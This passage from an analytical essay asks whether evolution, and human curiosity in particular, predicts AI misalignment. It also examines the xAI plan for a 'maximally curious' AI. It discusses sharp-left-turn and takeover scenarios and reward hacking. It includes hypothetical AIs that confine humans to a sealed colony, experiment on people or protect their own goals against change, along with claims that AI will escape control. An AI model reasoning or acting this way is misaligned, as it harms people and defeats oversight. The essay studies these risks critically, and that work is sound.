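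Critics reply that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number. If carriers of a gene always leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the gene will spread, even if it reduces everyone's offspring, carriers included, by 10 per cent once the whole species has it. Each animal will then leave 1.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91 times as many offspring as before, and a population that was stable will shrink by about 9 per cent a generation. Selection would remove a gene with the opposite effects, even though it would make the species flourish. A growing population therefore doesn't prove that its members are pursuing what selection favours. People with the most freedom to choose how many children to have often choose to have few, which tends to reduce their genes' share, and the Icelandic data on schooling fit that pattern.

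Cannell answers that groups and species compete as well as genes, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. Both sides have a point. We can use shares to judge whether individuals act as selection would favour, and total numbers to judge whether the outcome was a disaster for human genes. The second question is closer to what a developer would want to know about an AI.

Curiosity is Cannell's best evidence. Scientists may have fewer children because of their research, but fertiliser and vaccines have let billions of other people live, so the species gained even though the drive overshot. Yet the same drive also led to physics and so to nuclear weapons, and the score would fall to zero if some later discovery killed everyone. Human success is a single case, and its outcome is still unknown. Cannell acknowledges that we could never observe our own species having failed. One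 commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue in which he defends his view, called the argument circular because it counts humanity a success by assuming that advanced AI will not destroy it.

In the same discussion, Cannell concedes that the comparison with a whole species would break down if the first very capable AI suddenly took over the world. He says the better comparison would then be a single medieval person who gained powerful magic. He estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that such a person's world would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure, and he calls the equivalent for AI a high risk of doom.

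He expects many AIs to share power, so that their odd aims cancel out and whatever concern for people they have in common remains. Suppose each AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.1 and its other aims pull in a random direction with a typical strength of 1. Averaged over 10,000 independent AIs, the shared weight is still 0.1, but the random pull shrinks to about 0.01. This works only if the AIs' aims are independent. Human aims are partly independent because people have different genes and upbringings, but ten thousand copies of one model would share the same odd aim, and averaging would leave it at full strength. Even among people, curiosity does not cancel out across a population, because nearly everyone has it.

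In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), the researcher Katja Grace suggests that selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever goes on existing, and that humans could succeed by this standard, lasting a very long time and even spreading to other galaxies. Commenters object that selection does not act to maximise a species' total existence and will favour individuals who drive their own group extinct. One of them makes a point more relevant to AI, that surviving and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a species with almost any goals might spread through space. An AI could last just as well without doing what anyone wanted.

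### A take-off that came from culture

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the other half of the analogy, the sudden rise in human ability. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), he begins with the fact that most animals pass on little of what they learn. Each generation learns a great deal and then dies, the next starts almost from nothing, and only small genetic changes accumulate. Human culture let some of the learning survive.

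Pope estimates how much faster brains learn than genes change. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, that is still roughly 100,000 updates a generation. On this account, human brains had always learned far faster than genes could change, and culture began to preserve what they learned. The brains did not suddenly become much better at learning. The numbers are rough, since an update in a brain and a change in a gene pool are hardly comparable, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even with big errors.

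Pope argues that AI training contains no such hidden reserve. Developers put most of their computing into one large model, rather than letting millions of small models each learn for a long time and then deleting them all to make one slight improvement to the design. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) compares this to a single, continuous lifetime. To repeat the human jump, a developer would have to give an inner learner billions of times more computing than the process that designs it, with no supervision and no human values in its reward. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this.

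This fits the late take-off of science, which curiosity alone cannot explain. It also corrects the claim that human ability works almost everywhere, since children need years of teaching before they can do algebra. Pope thinks people's range widened because science kept adding to what each generation could learn from.

Pope's story can still hold even though some animals pass on learning, as adult meerkats do when they bring their pups disabled scorpions. If each generation can teach the next only a fixed amount, the species gains a fixed advantage, while a culture that adds to what it received keeps gaining. The harder objection is that nobody knows exactly what started human culture. If it was a particular invention, such as a richer form of language, it may have arrived abruptly, and AI might have an equivalent that nobody has thought to look for.

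There is one candidate for such a reserve. Pope wrote in April 2023, before language-model agents worked on long tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues object that what an agent learns during a task disappears when the text leaves its working memory, much as learning is lost at death in Pope's account. Giving agents a reliable way to keep and pool that learning would show whether the reserve exists. A sharp, general rise in ability would count against Pope, and a gradual one would support him.

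Pope accepts that AI progress could still be fast and describes two routes to it. In one, which looks much like curiosity, an AI might deliberately seek new training data that gave it useful abilities, for example by running its own cycle of biological experiments. In the other, AI helps with AI research. He expects both to be gentler than the human take-off and possible to study by experiment beforehand, and he expects alignment methods to carry over. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and doubts that combining any method with any advance would cause a catastrophic failure. However, those advances mostly made training cheaper or larger. An AI that chose its own training data would change what it learned, and human curiosity suggests that this can matter more than cost or scale.

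Pope makes a separate objection about goals. Soares's argument treats ancestral life as training and modern life as what happens afterwards, but a baby born today learns from birth in modern conditions, with the same inherited drives. Pope calls this a second training run in a new environment. His point is sound for a child who grows up with video games, but less so for adults who started taking the contraceptive pill in the 1960s after growing up without it, although they too were still learning. In a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Pope objects both to predicting an AI take-off from the human one and to keeping evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI. He considers learning within a lifetime a much better guide.

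### A designer who writes the drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Pope about that but is more worried. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer named Ev, who worked in Africa 100,000 years ago and wanted each person to have high fitness. The table compares his analogy with the usual one.

| AI development | Usual analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
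|---|---|---|
| Programmers | No equivalent | Ev |
| Code and reward function | No equivalent | Genes, including drives |
| Training | Natural selection over many generations | Learning during a life |
| Trained system | Modern humans | Adult humans |

Ev writes a learning method and a set of drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of people in the Africa of the time, sees that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, her design hasn't changed, but much of what people do surprises her. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She had made people enjoy exploring and looking out from high places because that helped them find food and spot threats. Now she finds them sitting indoors, exploring the landscapes of the video game *Zelda*.

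The surprises come from a loop in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them without limit. Each round gives people options that evolution never tested. Byrnes thinks that culture then tends to drift towards reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing what its designer wanted. Ice cream, social media and video games satisfy old drives more directly than anything in the African environment where those drives evolved.

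Curiosity is the drive that best fits Byrnes's analogy. Ev, its fictional designer, could make learning feel good but could not decide what people would learn, and their learning eventually led to *Zelda*. The analogy also avoids the weakest part of the original argument, which treats a blind process as if it had a goal, though it still has to give Ev a goal. Byrnes admits that it is pointless to ask whether she would be pleased with modern humans, since she is fictional and several different aims would have led her to the same design. The analogy matters because she would be surprised by them, and programmers might be similarly surprised by what they build.

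Real programmers can test a system before release, inspect its workings and watch what it does, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers supervision more important than testing, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still cannot predict what humanity will be like in the distant future.

Optimists also argue that it is easier to say what you want than to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous new virus can still object to making one, so an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to abilities nobody yet has. Byrnes accepts this reasoning if the AI's wish to be obedient or helpful is firm, but he doubts whether it would stay firm while the AI kept changing its own ideas and options. He gives the example of an AI that is meant to put its inventiveness into designing proteins but might also invent new ways to satisfy its own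 drives, as humans did with *Zelda*. He thinks preventing this is possible but won't happen by default, and he leans towards pessimism about AI overall.

A commenter on his post objects that evolution gave people a handful of crude drives, while developers train language models on millions of stories about how people felt, along with court judgments and works of philosophy. This difference makes a large surprise less likely, but a detailed description of what people value does not determine what a learner finds rewarding. For example, a person who knows every argument for going to bed may still stay up out of curiosity about how a novel ends.

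Byrnes answers that the break has not happened yet, so the good behaviour of present systems cannot settle the matter. That makes his view hard to test. Soares concedes that his own view has the same problem, and says that a proper theory of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing systems pass important thresholds of ability without a break. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that AI systems hardly ran the loop of invention by themselves. They have become much better at making discoveries since then, so evidence is beginning to arrive. If they invent more and more without human help and still behave much as their developers intended, that should count against both views.

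Researchers could test curiosity itself more specifically by training a system with a reward for learning, letting it build its own tools and surroundings, and seeing what it builds. If it makes instruments for studying the world, its drive has survived the change in its options. If it instead builds itself an endless supply of easy novelty, it has done what Ev's people did.

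## Would a highly capable AI be curious, and would that protect people?

That test would only work on a curious system, and a highly capable AI might not be curious. It would almost certainly investigate things, because better knowledge helps with almost any goal, but it could do so with no interest in knowledge itself. Training might still give it a drive to explore, especially if it started out knowing very little. Either way, people could not count on its curiosity to keep them safe, because a mind can find people interesting without caring what happens to them.

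### Investigating without enjoying it

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not have to be curious. Many people assume it would, since a mind that never explored would get stuck. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human curiosity has several parts, and that only the investigating helps a mind to predict and control its surroundings. When people notice something odd, they feel an impulse to investigate, want the answer and enjoy getting it. They also tend to approve of curiosity, and may feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish.

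An AI without curiosity could decide what to investigate without adding the emotion to itself. It could estimate what a piece of information is worth and pursue it when that exceeds the time and resources needed to get it. If its only alternative were never to investigate anything, it would have good reason to add curiosity, because something it had never learned about might destroy it.

Suppose an agent notices a discoloured patch of ground with a 1 per cent chance of something worth 500 underneath, and digging uses resources worth 3. Digging gains the agent 0.01 × 500 − 3 = 2 on average, so it should dig, even though it will find nothing 99 times in 100. If the chance is below 0.6 per cent, the agent should leave the patch alone, because the expected find is worth less than 0.006 × 500 = 3.

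Digging both answers the question and collects the prize. To separate the two, suppose the agent can first use a detector that always shows whether anything is there. The value of the detector's information is

value of information = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) × max<sub>a</sub> E[U | a, x] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U | a] − cost

Here x is a possible answer, p(x) is its probability, a is an action, and E[U | …] is the average benefit of that action given what the agent knows. The first term is the average benefit if the agent learns the answer before it acts, and the second is the best average benefit without the answer. With the detector, the agent digs only where there is something to find, which is worth 0.01 × (500 − 3) = 4.97 on average. Without it, the best choice is to dig anyway, which is worth 2 on average. The agent should therefore use the detector if doing so costs less than 2.97.

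If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the first two terms are equal and the information has no value. Curiosity doesn't follow this calculation. People risked a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, although by this measure the secret had no value to most of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom the same way. They argue that an agent can explore for as long as exploring is useful and then stop. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind, until the improvements became negligible. Then it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to care.

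### Information whose use nobody can foresee

Like information gain, the formula requires a list of possible answers, which the agent often lacks. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity may find treasure they had no reason to expect, while an agent that waits for a good estimate would walk past. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an inborn liking has the advantage in this case.

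Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's sense of what deserves a closer look is already a kind of estimate, which natural selection made for them. People are very curious about a strange squawking from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist when they wake up. Another kind of mind could study past cases in which apparently useless information turned out to matter, and work out which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might then always investigate squawks, but dig up patches only when digging takes little effort. It could decide this without knowing what it would find. If digging uses 3 units of resources, and 8 in 1,000 patches have held something worth 500 units on average, the expected gain is 0.008 × 500 − 3 = 1 unit per patch.

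This answers the objection in principle, but the agent needs a good record, which takes many attempts to build when successes are rare. Suppose it digs up 500 patches and finds nothing, losing 1,500. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, at which digging just breaks even, it would still find nothing in 500 patches about 5 per cent of the time. Selection could spread such losses over millions of animals. An AI could use humanity's written history or pool the experience of many copies of itself, which makes it much better placed than a single animal. But written history is biased because people seldom write about the empty holes, so a mind that learned from famous cases of successful curiosity would dig too often unless it corrected for this.

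An inherited drive can also misjudge what is worth learning. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor caused lightning, and students now often find the true explanation dull, although it is far more useful. Human curiosity is much older than physics, and selection has had little time to adjust it. An AI could revise its estimates of what is worth learning within its lifetime. In Sorg and colleagues' foraging world, for example, an agent that kept track of unchecked corridors did better than one that just liked variety. But the designers had given the first agent the right way to think about its world, and an agent in a new place would have to discover this for itself.

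No agent would have time to estimate the value of every fact it might learn, so even a very capable one would probably use shortcuts, such as looking briefly at anything odd. This habit could look just like curiosity to an observer until the agent learned that looking no longer helped. The agent would then drop the habit, whereas Singh and colleagues' box-opening agent would keep opening empty boxes until it died.

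### Whether an AI would keep the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing when they discuss an AI with no curiosity. They imagine one that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone tells it that it would be happier if it could feel the joy of discovery. The AI can correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards and would not want to change back. But it would then spend some resources on happiness instead of cubes, so the change is a loss by its present standards. For the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be content after taking it.

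They also make a comparison with opening car doors. People do it because they want to go somewhere, and nobody wishes for a drug that would make it delightful. Someone who took such a drug might keep opening and closing the door and never get to the shops.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, which would waste less effort on activities such as useless puzzle games. This claim is weaker because the titanium example counts against it. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would foresee that, without the drive, it would spend less time on discoveries it now finds fascinating, which would also be a loss by its present standards. They partly allow for this in a note, which limits the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

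So the question is mainly whether training would install such a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might. A language model could come to value some strategies for their own sake that were only useful during training, much as humans did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random could develop instincts about what to investigate. They expect any such instincts to differ from human curiosity, because there are many ways to get a complex mind to look into surprises.

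### Curiosity in the reward of a brain-like AI

Some researchers who expect advanced AI to learn much as a brain does think that its reward function would almost have to include a curiosity term. Their main reason is that rewards are rare, even more so in the world than in a video game. A learner that starts out ignorant cannot solve this problem by calculating the value of information, because the calculation needs a model of the world, which the learner can build only by exploring. Curiosity is also simple enough to exist in animals much simpler than humans. Programmers who wrote the reward function by hand would therefore probably include it just to make the system capable.

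The same researchers think the built-in reward for exploring might be needed only during the AI's "childhood". A mature system could look for information as a means to an end, as people do when they read a dull book because it will help with something they care about, even though curiosity tempts them to put it down. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, learned the value of a queen from winning and losing, without a built-in desire to keep it. In the same way, an AI could learn when exploring is useful, and the built-in reward for it could fade to nothing.

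An AI without curiosity may miss things, such as a fire hose in the corner of a burning house. If it were intelligent enough, it would correct the mistakes it noticed, but an overlooked fact often leaves no trace. The language-model agents that ignored planted solutions mostly showed no sign of knowing they had missed anything. A mature AI would need some policy of checking for the unexpected, and would have to keep checking even after a long run of checks had found nothing.

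The evidence for curiosity fading comes from small cases. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found its goal, and Dai and colleagues' language model did best when they kept its exploration bonus strong at first and then removed it. But removing a reward doesn't necessarily remove the drive to explore that a system learned from it. A system that keeps learning may lose that drive, while one whose settings stay fixed after training would keep whatever drive it had by then. A system able to protect its own goals would also keep the drive if it had come to value discovery.

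A curiosity term would not by itself direct the AI towards anything that people value. The AI might study the colours of pebbles, or spend its time on Rule 110, a simple procedure for colouring rows of cells that produces endlessly complicated patterns. One proposed remedy is to add a drive to attend to people and their language, like the built-in attraction to faces and voices that seems to help babies learn. Another is to reward empowerment, which is roughly how much the AI's actions can affect what happens to it later. This would draw the AI away from pebbles and towards tools, money and machines, which give it more influence. It would probably make the AI more capable, but an AI that enjoys having influence is an obvious danger.

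The argument for adding a curiosity bonus is strongest for an AI that learns from scratch. Amayuelas and colleagues note that a language model already has a great deal of general knowledge before it takes its first action, whereas most earlier work on curious machines assumed that the agent started with almost no knowledge. A model trained on the writing of curious people may need much less curiosity of its own, because it already has much of what they found out. That training could also give it some of their tastes without a bonus.

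### Discovery on problems that people chose

The AI mathematics of 2026 is a partial test of whether discovery needs curiosity. In October, OpenAI published results, some of them first-rate, from a run in which its model worked on about 4,000 problems that people had set.

Amayuelas and colleagues divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and they think developers have concentrated on answering. They accept that today's discovery systems direct some of their own work, such as choosing which candidate solution to inspect next, but only within a frame that people supply.

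Results like OpenAI's support Yudkowsky and Soares against the view that major discoveries require delight in discovery. A system that can solve hard problems it is given evidently doesn't need to have chosen them out of fascination. Two features of mathematics make this easier than in most kinds of investigation. A proof is either right or wrong, so a system can often tell when it has succeeded, whereas someone who digs up an odd patch of ground may not recognise what they have found. Mathematicians had also already done much of what would otherwise have required curiosity, by noticing the questions, stating them precisely and deciding which were worth working on.

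The results also don't show that the model had no curiosity. It may have picked up something like it in training, and we can't tell from a list of solved problems. Amayuelas and colleagues complain more generally that evaluators score even ambitious research systems on what they produce, without measuring whether their predictions improved along the way.

In September 2026 Terence Tao and other mathematicians argued that understanding is the real goal of mathematics. If they are right, solving problems is a stand-in for that goal, as curiosity was for fitness. People who solve problems usually gain understanding too, since a mathematician who cares about a problem tends to keep asking why the proof works and what else it might explain. A system that aims only for the answer has no reason to continue after it finds a correct proof. It could still produce understanding if that helped with the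 next problem or if people asked it to explain, but someone would have to want the understanding, as people do at present.

An AI could perhaps choose good questions without curiosity by estimating which ones tend to lead to further results. Its estimates would depend on what it wanted the results for. An AI that cared only about titanium cubes would do a lot of metallurgy and probably little number theory. To choose questions that mathematicians would enjoy, it would need either a taste like theirs or a good model of it. Researchers could test whether curiosity helps by comparing two systems that are identical except that one was trained with a reward for learning. They would give each system a field but no list of problems, then ask mathematicians to judge its questions without knowing where they came from. Better questions from the system trained with the reward would be evidence that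 curiosity helps. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a system as capable as those of 2026.

### The hope that a curious AI would keep people

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. In July 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, he said he wanted the company to build a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because people are interesting, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. He also thought this was safer than programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that a system that had learned what is good could easily switch to pursuing the opposite.

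*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a friend of its author who thought AI posed no threat to human survival because xAI would be the first to build a superintelligence and would make it maximally curious. The post separates valuing truth for the predictions it allows from valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. Musk's plan for xAI relies on the second kind, since an AI that valued knowledge only for its uses would keep people only as long as they were useful.

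A curious AI would have some reason to keep people alive. People keep producing new languages, inventions and jokes, so it could never finish learning about them. Killing them would also be irreversible, and an AI that can't foresee what it will want to know has reason to keep what it can't replace. Even a small chance of learning something valuable could be enough. If there is a 1 per cent chance that living people will one day show the AI something worth 500, and keeping them alive uses resources worth 3, the expected net benefit is 2.

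However, the AI could keep most of its chance of learning from people while using far fewer resources. Suppose a few thousand people in a sealed colony would give it a 0.9 per cent chance of the same discovery and use resources worth 0.1. The colony is then worth 0.009 × 500 − 0.1 = 4.4, more than twice as much as keeping everyone. Keeping everyone else adds only 0.5 to the expected benefit and uses resources worth another 2.9. These numbers are invented, but the colony would be the better choice for the AI whenever a small sample of people would teach it nearly as much as all of them.

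The writer Scott Alexander makes the moral objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he notes, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, returned to other experiments, such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander suspects that a curious superintelligence would find it more efficient to scan people and run simulations than to leave human society intact.

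The bonuses that engineers use may have the same problem. With a novelty bonus of 1/√n, an AI would earn 1 for studying its first person and about 0.00001 for the eight-billionth, so almost anything new would attract it more than another human. A reward for learning progress would also run out if the AI came to understand people well. A reward for prediction error would last, but random static could keep earning it even longer. Musk could answer that human societies never stop changing, but an impatient AI could make them change faster by causing wars or famines to see how people responded.

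Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the AI Musk describes. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI trained to act curious might pass every test by exploring ruins in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. But it might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easier if the solar system were empty. Or it might care only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children make the world harder to know. If its curiosity followed a mathematical measure of complexity, it might eventually prefer random noise to people.

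These cases are imaginary, so they show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Still, research on people and animals supports the main point, because scientists' interest in their subjects hasn't always protected them. That is why medical research needs rules about consent. An AI that was both caring and curious might want to rescue a man from a burning house and also want to see how he behaved in the fire. Greater curiosity would strengthen only the second motive. Alexander admires the goal of understanding the universe and objects only to making it the whole safety plan.

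Alexander would rather have developers learn to make AI follow orders first. People can use an obedient AI for ordinary work now and find its faults before it becomes powerful. They can also order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, whereas they might not be able to stop an AI that was curious from the start. Musk could object that this gives too much power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander replies that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't take that choice back. Alexander sees little evidence in language models that a moral AI might flip into its opposite, and says a curious AI could just as easily flip into one that prefers boring moon dust to interesting cities.

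### What Musk says now

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Musk still defends the plan, with less confidence about where it leads. In October 2026 he discussed it with his biographer Walter Isaacson, in a podcast interview whose release Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, announced. According to a Chinese translation in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important foundations for AI. A curious AI, he said, would want to support humanity and see what becomes of it, because a future in which people live on several planets is more interesting than a universe without them.

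He also warned against making an AI believe contradictory things. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them. It resolved the conflict by deciding to deliver them dead. The warning about conflicting goals is reasonable, but it also applies to Musk's plan, since an AI that wanted both to satisfy its curiosity and to look after people would sometimes have to choose between them.

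Later in the interview, Isaacson asked whether AI would end up in charge. Musk doubted that people could give orders to an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than they are, and thought it probably wouldn't care about them. He compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees, whose lives humans mostly don't try to manage. The comparison conflicts with the hope that the AI would support humanity because it found people interesting. Many people find chimpanzees fascinating, yet the species is endangered, largely because people want its forests for other purposes.

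Musk had made a similar argument in August. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report by The Information that Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, since it shouldn't matter who builds something that nobody can control. The argument is coherent if the AI keeps the motives its builder gave it after the builder loses control, but then the builder must choose the right motives and successfully install them.

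Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI has already shown that it can't install them. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from their supplement, describes what happened when xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support with good evidence. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please. At times it answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up his opinions on controversial subjects. This shows that an instruction to be frank can have unintended effects. It's weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI was changing what Grok would say rather than rewarding it for learning.

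Their other objection would apply even if xAI succeeded. An AI that valued truth above everything else would have little use for happy, free people, because a large computer or a particle accelerator would produce more truths with the same resources. As in the sealed colony, the AI would weigh the energy and materials that people use up.

In the interview, Musk also proposed a safeguard that does not depend on what an AI finds interesting. He wants AI companies to let competitors test each new model for a week before its release. If a competitor found that the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the company would have to fix it before releasing it. Such tests could catch dangerous abilities, but a week would probably be too short to find out what a system would want to investigate if nobody could stop it.
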